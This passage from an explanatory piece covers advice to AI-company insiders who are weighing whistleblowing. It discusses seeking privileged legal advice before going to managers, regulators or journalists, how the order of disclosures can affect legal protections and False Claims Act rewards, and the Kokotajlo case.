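AIWI suggests that insiders who are unsure about a problem start with Third Opinion, then contact a group whose lawyers can offer legal privilege. Unless the matter is urgent, it recommends approaching one group at a time so that fewer people know about the case. Applications for money come after the first legal advice. It recommends getting that advice before taking any action, because even raising a concern with a manager can lead to retaliation.

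Hush Line also recommends finding a lawyer first, and warns that going to journalists first can forfeit whistleblower protections in some American cases. Many AI insiders would have no protection for talking to the press in either order. But a lawyer might tell Reyes to report to an agency first, so that at least one of her disclosures was protected. The order can also affect rewards, because the False Claims Act can block a lawsuit based on allegations already in the news, unless the person suing was their original source.

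The groups that give this advice also provide the services they recommend, and nobody seems to have compared outcomes for insiders who saw a lawyer first and those who did not. In the best-known AI case, AIWI reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented the Right to Warn group for free, approached Daniel Kokotajlo only after Vox had published its article on OpenAI's exit agreements. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had revealed that he refused to sign a contract, which is much less risky than giving a reporter internal test results.

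An employee with nothing to report can still ask a lawyer to read her NDA and explain which laws cover her job. Unlike a friendly chat with a reporter, that conversation would be privileged and would not break a company rule on press contact.
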